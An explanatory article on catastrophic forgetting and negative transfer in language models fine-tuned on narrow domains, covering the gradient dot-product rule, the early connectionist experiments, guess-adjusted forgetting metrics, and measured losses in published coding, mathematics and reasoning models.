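# Forgetting and negative transfer in language models fine-tuned on narrow domains

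## What forgetting and negative transfer are, and why they happen

Forgetting is the loss of an ability that a neural network already had, caused by further training on something else. Two cognitive scientists described it in small networks in 1989 as "catastrophic interference", and it is also called "catastrophic forgetting". It matters for language models because developers usually take a general model and train it further to write code, solve mathematics problems or refuse certain requests. Each round of training changes weights that the model's other abilities also depend on, so the model may improve at the target task while getting worse at something nobody thought to test.

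### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They track progress with the loss, which for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

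Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each batch of text, the training program computes how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. These values together form the gradient. The program then moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, with the distance set by the learning rate, η, and repeats the process with the next batch. Nobody assigns particular weights to particular subjects, and many weights that help predict the next line of a Python program also help predict the next word of a recipe. When a batch contains only Python, the program calculates the changes to these weights without considering how they affect predictions about recipes.

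Later stages use the same training method on different data. In continued pretraining, the model keeps learning to predict the next word, now on a large body of raw text from one domain. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which their developers made from a general model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data or tasks, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers write or collect prompts with the answers they want, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. Instruction tuning, which teaches a raw text predictor to respond to requests, is mostly SFT. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts instead of learning from supplied answers. A scorer rates the attempts, for example by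 whether a program passes its tests, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

The parent model is the model just before the fine-tuning under discussion, and it may already have been fine-tuned. If a developer fine-tunes a coding model on security research, the parent is the coding model, which may already have lost some abilities in earlier training.

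### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Forgetting is a drop in performance on something the parent model could do, caused by later training on something else. For example, a parent model that answers questions about European history well may get them wrong after a developer trains it further on nothing but code.

Negative transfer is a broader term than forgetting. It covers any case in which training on one task worsens performance on another, including a task the model hasn't learned yet. For example, training on code might make a model slower to learn law, or training two skills together might leave it worse at each than separate training would have. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, a study of people adapting their movements to new conditions, distinguishes whether adapting to one set of circumstances causes poor performance in another (negative transfer) from whether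 a later change undoes the benefit of earlier learning (forgetting).

Forgetting and negative transfer both happen through interference, in which an update that helps one task changes weights that another task relies on and makes the model worse at it. Papers use the word loosely. A footnote in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) notes that the literature commonly uses "interference" for negative transfer to either earlier or later tasks.

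Backward transfer is a gain on an older task that comes from training on a newer one, though some papers define it more broadly. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2019) defines it as the influence of a current task on a previous one, whether good or bad. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measure it with a number that can be positive or negative, so many later papers call forgetting "negative backward transfer". Harmon and colleagues use the term only for gains, which is more convenient. They compare a model's answers to each question before and after training. A change from right to wrong counts as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer, and one training run can produce many of both.

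### The first-order rule

A short calculation shows when training on one task will harm another. Write θ for the full list of weights. Task A is the one in training, task B is the one left alone, and L_A and L_B are their losses. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of those losses at the current weights. One step of gradient descent on task A gives new weights:

θ′ = θ − η g_A

When the weights move a little, a smooth loss changes by approximately its gradient times the move, summed over all the weights. (This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, hence the name of the rule.) For task B that means:

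L_B(θ′) ≈ L_B(θ) + g_B · (θ′ − θ) = L_B(θ) − η (g_A · g_B)

So the change in task B's loss is about −η (g_A · g_B), where g_A · g_B is the dot product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If the dot product is positive, the step on task A also improves task B, and if it is negative, the step makes task B worse. Riemer and colleagues define transfer and interference between two training examples by this sign. The dot product is the same in either order, so at any given setting of the weights, if a small step on A harms B, a small step on B harms A.

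In a model with two weights, a gradient descent step on task A with a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of (3, 1) lowers the first weight by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. Task A's loss falls by about 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10. The change in task B's loss depends on task B's gradient.

| Case | Gradient of task B | Dot product with (3, 1) | Change in task B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (2, 1) | 6 + 1 = 7 | −0.07 (better) |
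| Orthogonal | (−1, 3) | −3 + 3 = 0 | 0 |
| Opposed | (−2, 1) | −6 + 1 = −5 | +0.05 (worse) |

In the opposed case, lowering the second weight helps both tasks, but changing the first weight to help one task harms the other, and this effect is larger. In the orthogonal case, both tasks use both weights, but the harm from changing one weight exactly cancels the benefit from changing the other. The dot product is also zero if the tasks use separate weights, and then training on one can't help the other.

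The rule holds for one small step, but a fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands, and task B's gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose, in the same example, that task A's gradient stays at (3, 1) while task B's loss curves upward at the same rate in every direction (a second derivative of 1). In the orthogonal case, the first step raises task B's loss by only 0.0005. After 100 steps the increase is 5, because the two gradients, which began at right angles, have become opposed. In the aligned case, task B improves for 70 steps, then declines, and after 140 steps it is back where it started and still getting worse. Real gradients shrink and turn as a model learns, so these figures only illustrate why a short run can look harmless when a long one is not.

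Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how well this sort of reasoning applies to language models. They fine-tuned models on new facts and tracked a set of older facts that the models were meant to retain. For each older fact, they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. A model has forgotten a fact once its margin drops below zero. They made small changes to the weights, recorded how the margins changed, and used the results to build a first-order model. Its predictions for new small changes correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998 across models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But five predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than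 the largest one on which they had checked the first-order model.

Su and Zhang used plain gradient descent for the run they studied, but most developers use Adam, a variant that rescales each weight's step according to the recent history of its gradients. With Adam, the rule has to use Adam's step in place of g_A, which can flip the sign of the result. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, so a task A gradient of (3, 1) acts like (1, 1). If task B's gradient is (1, −2), plain gradient descent helps task B (3 − 2 = 1) and Adam harms it (1 − 2 = −1). In Su and Zhang's tests under Adam, the response to a nudge stopped being proportional to the nudge's size after about ten steps.

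The first-order rule therefore explains why forgetting happens but predicts poorly how much a particular run will cause. It also shows that the harm from one step grows with two quantities a developer can control, the learning rate and the size of task A's gradient. That gradient tends to be large when the model assigns low probability to the new data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives an upper bound on the forgetting in a single step. The bound's leading term is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss on the new data.

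### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the effect in a network that learned to add. They trained it on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1 until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 that include a 2, while continuing to test it on the first set. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the second. Accuracy was 1% five rounds later and zero by the fifteenth round. In the first rounds, the network even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets.

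Their other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory in which Barnes and Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the old pairs gradually. They still remembered about half of them after an amount of new practice that left the network with almost none. When McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on both lists together, it learned both without trouble, so it could hold all the pairs and the forgetting came from the order of training. They tried changing the number of units and the learning rate, training longer on the first list, and freezing some of the connections, but none of this reduced the forgetting to an acceptable level.

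Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in a different task. He trained networks on items one after another, then tested whether they could tell those items from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Unlike people, they also did not get steadily better at telling old items from new as they learned more, and in some cases they got worse. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one that started with some memory already in place, and none solved both problems.

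French attributes forgetting to the way neural networks spread each piece of knowledge over many shared weights. This sharing lets a network generalise, because what it learns from one example carries over to similar ones, but it also means that learning something new disturbs what the network already knows. A lookup table can add entries without changing old ones, but it can't generalise to cases it lacks. The difficulty of building a system that responds to new input without losing old learning is called the stability–plasticity problem. Early researchers reduced forgetting by making the network's internal patterns overlap less, but this made it generalise less well. Riemer and colleagues make the same point about gradients. Sharing fewer weights reduces interference, but it also reduces the chance that learning one thing improves another.

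In 1993, McRae and Hetherington showed that first training a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain eliminated catastrophic interference in later learning. French's explanation is that new examples from such a domain resemble what the network has already learned, so the network needs to change little to learn them. A pretrained language model is in a similar position, with a far larger training sample than networks had in 1993. This may partly explain why Harmon and colleagues, who compared nearly thirty models with their parent models, found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than the older literature would have predicted.

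### Two questions for a developer

Under the first-order rule, a developer who wants to teach a model a new skill without losing old ones would aim for small steps and dot products that are zero or positive. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports less forgetting with a low fine-tuning learning rate and with replay, which means mixing old material into the new. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language* (2025) combines replay with a procedure that pushes the gradients of old and new data into agreement.

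The other question is whether specialisation could remove skills a laboratory doesn't want a model to have. A laboratory might want a model that does AI safety research, or research in general, at a high level but is bad at dangerous skills such as exploiting software flaws or helping to make weapons. Training on research might weaken those skills, either as a side effect or with some deliberate help. There is reason to doubt that it would do so as a side effect. Interference needs opposed gradients, and research engineering and software exploitation both depend on reading code closely, so their gradients may well be aligned. In that case, the research training would strengthen the skill the laboratory wanted to remove. Any weakness that did appear might also be shallow. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small models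 on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but they could still interpret them in context until the fine-tuning had gone on for orders of magnitude longer.

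## Measuring what a fine-tuned model has lost

To measure forgetting, a developer chooses tests of abilities that the new training doesn't cover, gives the same questions to the parent model and the fine-tuned model, and compares their answers to each question. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the questions and scoring the answers correctly, since the arithmetic is simple.

### Choosing the tests

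A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned models on chemistry questions, calling software tools and bar exam questions, then used benchmarks in nine categories to look for losses. Four categories are multiple choice and cover general knowledge (MMLU, which spans 57 subjects), common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, and avoiding common falsehoods. In the other five, the model writes its own answers. Three of these cover code, mathematics and following precise instructions (IFEval), and two test how the model handles harmful requests.

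The tests for forgetting shouldn't cover the fine-tuning domain, because gains there would offset losses elsewhere. MMLU includes law and chemistry, so after fine-tuning on either, it is safer to report that subject separately.

A narrow set of benchmarks can miss a large loss. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its scores rose by 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% on IFEval, but its score for multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. CapTrack uses about 19,300 questions from 28 benchmarks, sorted into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default (how long its answers are, which requests it refuses), and how reliably it follows instructions, such as to use a given format or cite a source.

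A few tests may be enough to rank dozens of trial runs, but a claim that the finished model has kept its abilities needs a broad set of tests. Joshi and colleagues found that scores in most of their nine categories rose and fell together as they varied the training settings, and that they chose the same settings whether they used all nine categories or only three (MMLU, mathematics and refusals). Thede and colleagues, who tested a wider range of abilities, found little redundancy among their measures.

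### Counting the answers that change

Harmon and colleagues express forgetting (F) and backward transfer (BT) as shares of all N questions:

F = (number right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (number wrong before and right after) / N

The fall in average accuracy is F − BT, so the average stays the same whether fine-tuning changed nothing or caused losses and gains that cancel. Suppose a parent model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. The fine-tuned model gets 120 of those wrong, but it also gets 120 of the other 200 right. Both models score 80%, but the fine-tuned model fails on 15% of the questions its parent got right. Harmon and colleagues point to legal and medical uses, where people come to rely on a model for particular kinds of question and a stable average would not show them that it had become worse at those questions.

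In measurements of coding models, some subjects showed low forgetting by average score but moderate forgetting when counted question by question. Part of that difference is built in, because the question-by-question measure, F, can never be smaller than the fall in the average. Some answers also change by chance.

### The correction for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess right the first time and wrong the second, with no change in what it knows. If two models answer yes-or-no questions at random, 25% of the questions will go from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. A guess is then wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so with accuracy a, the share of questions the model got right by luck is:

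x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

They multiply the parent's lucky share by the fine-tuned model's error rate, which gives an estimate of the right-to-wrong changes due to chance. Then they subtract it, and set any negative result to zero:

F_chance = (1 − a_pre) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

They correct backward transfer in the same way, and its chance term has the same value. Raw counts are enough for free-form questions, because a blind guess almost never succeeds.

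If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and the fine-tuned model correctly answers no question that the parent missed, raw forgetting is 10 points. The parent was wrong on 20% of the questions, so its lucky share, the estimated fraction it got right by guessing, is 0.20 / 3 = 0.067. Multiplying this by the fine-tuned model's 30% error rate gives a chance term of 0.067 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points, which leaves 8 points of adjusted forgetting.

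The paper's text gives "about 6%" for this example, both in the October 2025 preprint by Harmon and colleagues and in the version published at ICLR 2026. That figure would need a chance term of 4 points, twice what the formula gives. The formula defines the metric, so 8% is the figure to use.

The correction also seems too small for a model that can answer most questions without guessing. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, and the model scored 80% both times. Under the paper's assumption, it answers 73.3% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the other 26.7%. If it guesses afresh each time, it will be right and then wrong on 1/4 × 3/4 of those, which is 5% of all the questions. The formula subtracts only 0.067 × 0.20, or 1.3 points, which leaves 3.7 points of forgetting where there was none. This happens because the formula applies the overall error rate of 20% to guessed questions,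 where the error rate is 75%.

| 1,000 four-option questions, 800 right before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy after | Adjusted forgetting (points) | Adjusted backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 100 | 0 | 70% | 8.0 | 0 |
| Equal losses and gains | 120 | 120 | 80% | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Fresh guesses, no change in knowledge | 50 | 50 | 80% | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Real models don't guess evenly and often repeat the same wrong answer, so the noise has to be measured. The direct check is to run the parent twice and count how many answers change. In a related check, Harmon and colleagues counted a question only when two runs of the parent agreed with each other and two runs of the fine-tuned model did too. This stricter measure correlated strongly with the adjusted one across their benchmarks, which supports their ranking of models and subjects more than the exact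 size of each figure.

### How much there was to lose

A model can't forget what it never knew. Harmon and colleagues set the ceiling on forgetting at the share of questions the parent truly knew:

F_max = (k × a_pre − 1) / (k − 1)

For the parent that scored 80% on four-option questions, the ceiling on adjusted forgetting is 73.3 points, so a loss of 8 points is about 11% of what it could answer without guessing. A parent that scored 40% has a ceiling of 20 points, so the same loss would be 40% of what it could answer without guessing. At 25%, the guessing rate, the ceiling is zero and the test can't show any forgetting. The paper's introduction describes adjusted forgetting as a fraction of the questions the model could answer without guessing, but the formula divides by all the questions. Dividing the result by the ceiling gives the fraction described in the introduction.

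Papers also report losses in different units. Thede and colleagues measure change relative to the parent's score, so a fall from 80% to 70% counts as a 12.5% loss, which they class as "major". Harmon and colleagues would report the same fall as 8 points if the model got no new questions right, and they call anything under 10 points low.

### Comparing training methods fairly

A single fine-tuning run shows the effect of one combination of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update). A method that appears to cause little forgetting may have taught the model little, so a fair comparison requires equal gains on the new task.

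Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting under SFT and RL by training dozens of models with the two methods under different hyperparameters. They plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on unrelated benchmarks. A model is on its method's Pareto frontier if no other model trained with that method does at least as well on both scores and better on one. The two frontiers show how much of the older ability each method kept at a given score on the new task.

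Joshi and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools in two SFT runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size. The first run scored 67.4% on the tool test and 54.3% on a battery of six older abilities, and the second scored 66.3% and 63.5%. The parent model averaged 65.0% on the battery. Someone who picked the run with the better tool score would report that the model lost 10.7 points on older abilities, while someone who picked the other would report a loss of 1.4. The tool test has 97 questions, so the two runs' tool scores differ by a single question.

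Another way to compare methods is to set a forgetting budget and ask which method gains most without exceeding it. The answer can change with the budget. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the right answer. On bar exam questions with a 2-point budget, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 8.6. With a 3-point budget, SFT still gained 7.3 but self-distillation gained 18.5. On chemistry with a 2-point budget, SFT gained more, 34.6 points to 31.2.

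The measured trade-off between learning the target task and forgetting older ones also depends on how thoroughly the experimenters searched the training settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT with a small learning rate forgot less but couldn't reach the same score on the target task, even with longer training. Joshi and colleagues repeated one of its experiments with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch. In their run, SFT matched RL's score with no loss on the older tasks.

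When researchers try many settings, the best score is partly due to luck. Joshi and colleagues therefore split most of their tests in two, chose settings on one part and reported scores on the other. The tool test had only 97 questions, too few to split, so they chose settings and reported scores on the same questions, which may inflate every method's score on that task.

### Errors that mislead

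False losses most often come from the scoring program, which usually looks for an answer in a fixed form, such as a letter on the last line. Specialised models drift away from that form. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that assigned the right answer to a variable and printed it, and others that replied with a number when the test required the letter beside it. They had a second language model read the answers instead, which reduced the apparent losses of one mathematics model that had been an outlier but left the overall trends the same. Their prompt to the second model included the correct answer, which could make it too lenient. Reading a sample of the answers that changed from right to wrong by hand is slow, but it catches both kinds of mistake.

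Some benchmarks have no single right answer and need a language model as judge. Thede and colleagues used judges for 14 of their 52 measures, and when they tried ten different judges, the changes relative to the parent model varied by only 1.1 percentage points on average. A broken format can be a real loss if the developer's software has to read the output, so it is best to score format and content separately.

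Prompts cause a similar error. A model straight from pretraining often needs a few worked examples in the prompt before it answers in the expected way. When Harmon and colleagues gave such models a bare question in a chat format, the coding and mathematics versions seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but most of the loss disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. However, giving worked examples to a parent model and a plain question to its instruction-tuned descendant mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the training. Trying several prompts on each model and comparing each model's best result reduces the problem. This doesn't work well for tests of safety or truthfulness, because worked examples would steer the behaviour being tested, so Harmon and colleagues ran safety tests only where both models already followed instructions.

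Chance affects scores on small tests most. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score about 4 points above or below that on 100 questions, and about 1.3 points above or below it on 1,000. Suppose a fine-tuned model loses three correct answers and gains one on a 100-question test. Its score drops 2 points, but if losses and gains were equally likely, at least three of the four changes would be losses almost a third of the time. A developer who checks a hundred small categories should expect several scores to fall by chance alone.

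Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times. Repeating the test doesn't measure the randomness of fine-tuning, which requires training the model more than once. Joshi and colleagues averaged over three seeds, and the standard deviation of the gains on the bar exam was as high as 2.5 points.

Contamination means that the training data contains the test questions. Joshi and colleagues found 44 exact copies of their training questions among 1,194 bar exam test questions and removed them. Many of the rest are reworded versions of training questions, so the score partly measures recall. Contamination can distort the battery's results in either direction. If the parent memorised a benchmark during pretraining, losing the memorised answers looks like losing the ability. If the fine-tuning data contains the benchmark,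 it can hide a real loss. Reworded questions help to separate memory from skill, and Thede and colleagues include rephrased versions of two benchmarks in their battery. Different versions of a test can also share a name. The 97 tool questions are a revision of an older set of 100 that drops 32 questions, many of them hard, and adds 29 that are easier to improve on, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

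### What a lower score can and can't show

A drop that remains after these checks shows that the model does worse on those questions when they are asked that way. That is a real loss for its users, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still holds, and the same caution applies to their finding that most specialised models show little to moderate forgetting.

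At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by roughly 20 to 49 points on free-form tests and by 3 to 8 on fixed-choice tests. Damage to the model's ability to produce a usable answer would explain the difference, but the two groups of tests also measure different abilities. Asking the model the same questions in both forms would help separate these explanations. Probing the model's internal representations and briefly retraining it can provide more evidence.

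A stable score is also limited evidence that fine-tuning preserved a model's abilities, because the battery tests only some of them and can show little loss in those where the parent model was already weak.

A developer who claims that a model can no longer do something dangerous must take care not to underestimate it. A model can look weaker than it is if the prompt is unsuitable, the scorer can't read the format of the answer, or the answer is cut off at a length limit. These errors are an inconvenience when the aim is to preserve an ability, but they can hide a dangerous ability when the aim is to show that it is gone. A test of inability should therefore give the model its best chance, with several prompts, repeated attempts and a person reading the failures. Refusals should be counted separately, since the scorer may mark them wrong even when the model could have answered.

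## How much general ability specialised models have lost

Published estimates of how much general ability specialised models lose vary widely. Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting of 6 to 8 points in a family of coding models. A study from October 2026 found that general scores fell by an average of 33 points in models specialised for mathematics, coding or nutrition. The two results are compatible because Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the October 2026 study mostly tested whether models still follow instructions and reply in the right language. The breadth of the training data and the parent model's starting level explain some of the remaining difference.

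### Small models trained on five tasks in a row

An early measurement in generative models came from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in sequence: simplifying a text, replying to someone in an emotional situation, writing the question that a long answer addresses, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines under constraints such as a required keyword. During each task, the models saw no data from the earlier ones. The researchers tracked general ability with six sets of reasoning and common-sense questions, reading comprehension questions from school exams, and MMLU.

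| Model | MMLU (%), before and after | Reasoning (%), before and after | Reading comprehension (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 36.8 → 27.3 |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

Blind guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so three of these four models finished at about the level of guessing.

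Larger models appeared to forget more. Luo and colleagues measured each fall relative to the starting score and averaged the falls over the five stages. On MMLU, the average was 9.5% for the smallest BLOOMZ and 18.4% for the largest. They suggest that the larger model lost more because it started higher and all the models ended with about the same score. The ceiling formula from the previous section supports this. A parent that scores 27.2% on four-option questions can answer only about 3% of them without guessing, and one that scores 33.1% can answer about 11%. Both models lost nearly all of this ability, so comparing them shows little about whether size protects a model.

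mT0, a 3.7-billion-parameter model of a different design, fell from 31.0% to 20.1% on MMLU. Lost knowledge alone can't explain this drop, because a model that had forgotten the answers would score about 25% by guessing. Part of the drop probably came from the way mT0 chose among the options.

General instruction tuning beforehand reduced forgetting in LLaMA but not in BLOOM. Alpaca, which is LLaMA trained on 52,000 varied instructions, lost about 7 points in reading comprehension, while LLaMA lost 14. Mixing 10,000 of Alpaca's training examples into LLaMA's five tasks also helped. LLaMA's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30% with the extra examples and to 26.8% without them. But BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM did, although it started higher and still finished slightly ahead.

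On pairs of sentences that differ in whether they fit a stereotype, the largest BLOOMZ model preferred the stereotyped sentence 65.8% of the time before training and 60.6% after, where 50% would mean no preference. The researchers interpreted this as a reduction in bias, but a model that was getting worse at telling likely sentences from unlikely ones would also drift towards 50%, so the change could be another sign of damage.

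These results come from weak parent models and an unusual training schedule. Luo and colleagues trained on the tasks in only one order and lacked the computing power for larger models.

### Published models and their parents

Harmon and colleagues reviewed ten earlier papers on language models and rated most of them as reporting high levels of forgetting. They then studied models that people use, comparing nearly thirty published models with their parent models on 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered close to 100 subjects, which they sorted into nine categories.

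The table shows some of their results in points, adjusted for lucky guesses. The last column divides forgetting by the ceiling, which is the share of questions the parent model could answer without guessing.

| Model | Training | Trained by | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Share of ceiling forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Continued pretraining on code | Parent's maker | 7.6 | 6.2 | 13% |
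| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Continued pretraining on mathematics | Parent's maker | 12.9 | 6.3 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | RL on top of Qwen2.5-Math | Parent's maker | 21.4 | 6.7 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | Instruction tuning | Parent's maker | 8.2 | 11.0 | 14% |
| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | Parent's maker | 5.4 | 10.3 | 7% |
| LIMO 32B | Reasoning, small dataset | Another team | 2.6 | 6.2 | 3% |
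| INTELLECT-2 32B | Reasoning, RL | Another team | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Reasoning, several subjects | Another team | 8.4 | 9.7 | 14% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning, code | Another team | 17.7 | 6.7 | 28% |
| OpenMath2 8B | Reasoning, mathematics | Another team | 28.8 | 4.2 | 53% |

(7B means 7 billion parameters.)

The coding models lost little on balance. Across four sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder lost 6.4 to 8.0 points and gained 4.2 to 6.2. The net losses tended to be in factual subjects. The 7B model lost 7.0 points and gained 2.2 on the humanities and social sciences, but lost 9.0 and gained 13.8 on common sense.

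The mathematics models did worse. Qwen2.5-Math lost 20.0 points on the humanities and social sciences. Even on the mathematics questions in these tests, which are multiple choice, it lost 7.5 points and gained only 4.3. The RL stage that followed did more damage. Harmon and colleagues estimate that the general parent could answer about 60% of the questions without guessing, Qwen2.5-Math about 50% and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct about 30%. They read individual answers from the last model and found that it often failed to follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Much of the second fall may therefore reflect a failure to answer properly rather than lost knowledge, but a user would see poor answers either way.

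Instruction tuning and reasoning training brought large gains as well as losses. Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B gained 19.0 points in mathematics and 14.6 in logic, and QwQ gained 22.5 in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues attribute many of these gains to better use of knowledge already in the parent model.

The paper's summary reports that forgetting spiked in two categories with misleading labels, "Culture" and "Knowledge". "Culture" contains just two tasks, one on whether sentences about sport are plausible and one on film recommendations. "Knowledge" contains a task on counting objects, a story comprehension test and two small MMLU subjects. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3 points on "Culture" and 20.6 on "Knowledge" when its maker instruction-tuned it. It lost 7.6 points on liberal arts, which includes history, law, geography and politics, and 5.9 on the category that includes medicine and the natural sciences.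 In both of these categories it gained more than it lost. The tuned model and its parent also received different prompts, which may have added to the spikes. Qwen2.5-Coder received the same kind of prompt as its parent, and its "Culture" losses were smaller, at 9 to 12 points.

A developer choosing between a coding model and a general one needs to compare the two finished models. Harmon and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of both with the same kind of prompt, so their figures allow this comparison.

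| Size | General model (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | Coding model (Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 52.7% | 40.4% | 12.3 |
| 7B | 62.1% | 54.9% | 7.2 |
| 14B | 71.3% | 65.8% | 5.5 |
| 32B | 74.3% | 71.2% | 3.1 |

The percentages are the estimated shares of questions that each model could answer without guessing. Larger models lost steadily less general ability when they were specialised. Luo and colleagues found the opposite in models that had almost no general ability to begin with.

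Results varied most among reasoning models that outside teams had trained from instruction-tuned parents. INTELLECT-2 barely changed, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that it learned little, since it also gained almost nothing on the mathematics benchmarks it was meant to improve on. The Nemotron code models and OpenMath2 lost far more than any model the Qwen team made except Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. Some of that loss reflects the form of their answers, the scoring problem described in the previous section. OpenThinker3, which was trained on a mixture of subjects, lost less than half as much as the Nemotron model of the same size, but Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the pattern.

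Averaging a specialised model's weights with its parent's, in an attempt to undo the forgetting, made Qwen2.5-Coder worse. The averaged OpenThinker3 repeated words and phrases, usually without reaching an answer. Only an earlier OpenThinker model improved, and only slightly.

### The average fall of 33 points

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their instruction-tuned parent models. Eight were mathematics models and eight were coding models, all popular downloads made by teams other than the parent's maker. The researchers trained the other three themselves to estimate the nutritional content of meals.

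The models became much better at their new tasks. The mathematics models went from 11.3% to 56.0% on the 2024 questions of a competition for American school students, and the coding models from 20.1% to 55.5% on a set of programming problems. Over the same training, scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. That figure is the plain mean of these eleven results:

| Models | Test | What earns a point | Parent | Fine-tuned |
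|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval | Obeying every checkable instruction in the prompt | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | MathIF | Obeying constraints attached to a mathematics problem | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | MGSM | Writing the word for "answer" in the question's language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | IFEval | Obeying every checkable instruction in the prompt | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBenchIF | Writing exactly three comment lines in a program | 31.5 | 19.1 |
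| Coding | SQuAD2.0 | Answering from an English passage, or recognising that it has no answer | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Coding | FQuAD2.0 | The same with French passages | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| Coding | CoQA | Answering the last question in a conversation about a passage | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Coding | ACPBench | Answering yes-or-no questions about planning | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Meals not described in English | Replying in the language of the description | 77.3 | 1.9 |
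| Nutrition | Input unrelated to food | Not inventing a meal | 98.8 | 22.6 |

Seven of the eleven results measure how well a model follows instructions or its choice of language, and these fell by 40 points on average. The other four, on reading and planning, fell by an average of 21 points. None of them tests facts that the model has to remember, because the reading tests supply the passage.

MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages, but this study scored only whether the model introduced its answer with the right word in the right language. A model that solved a Bengali problem and wrote "Answer" in English would fail, so the fall in score from 90.6 to 50.2 does not show a loss of mathematical ability outside English.

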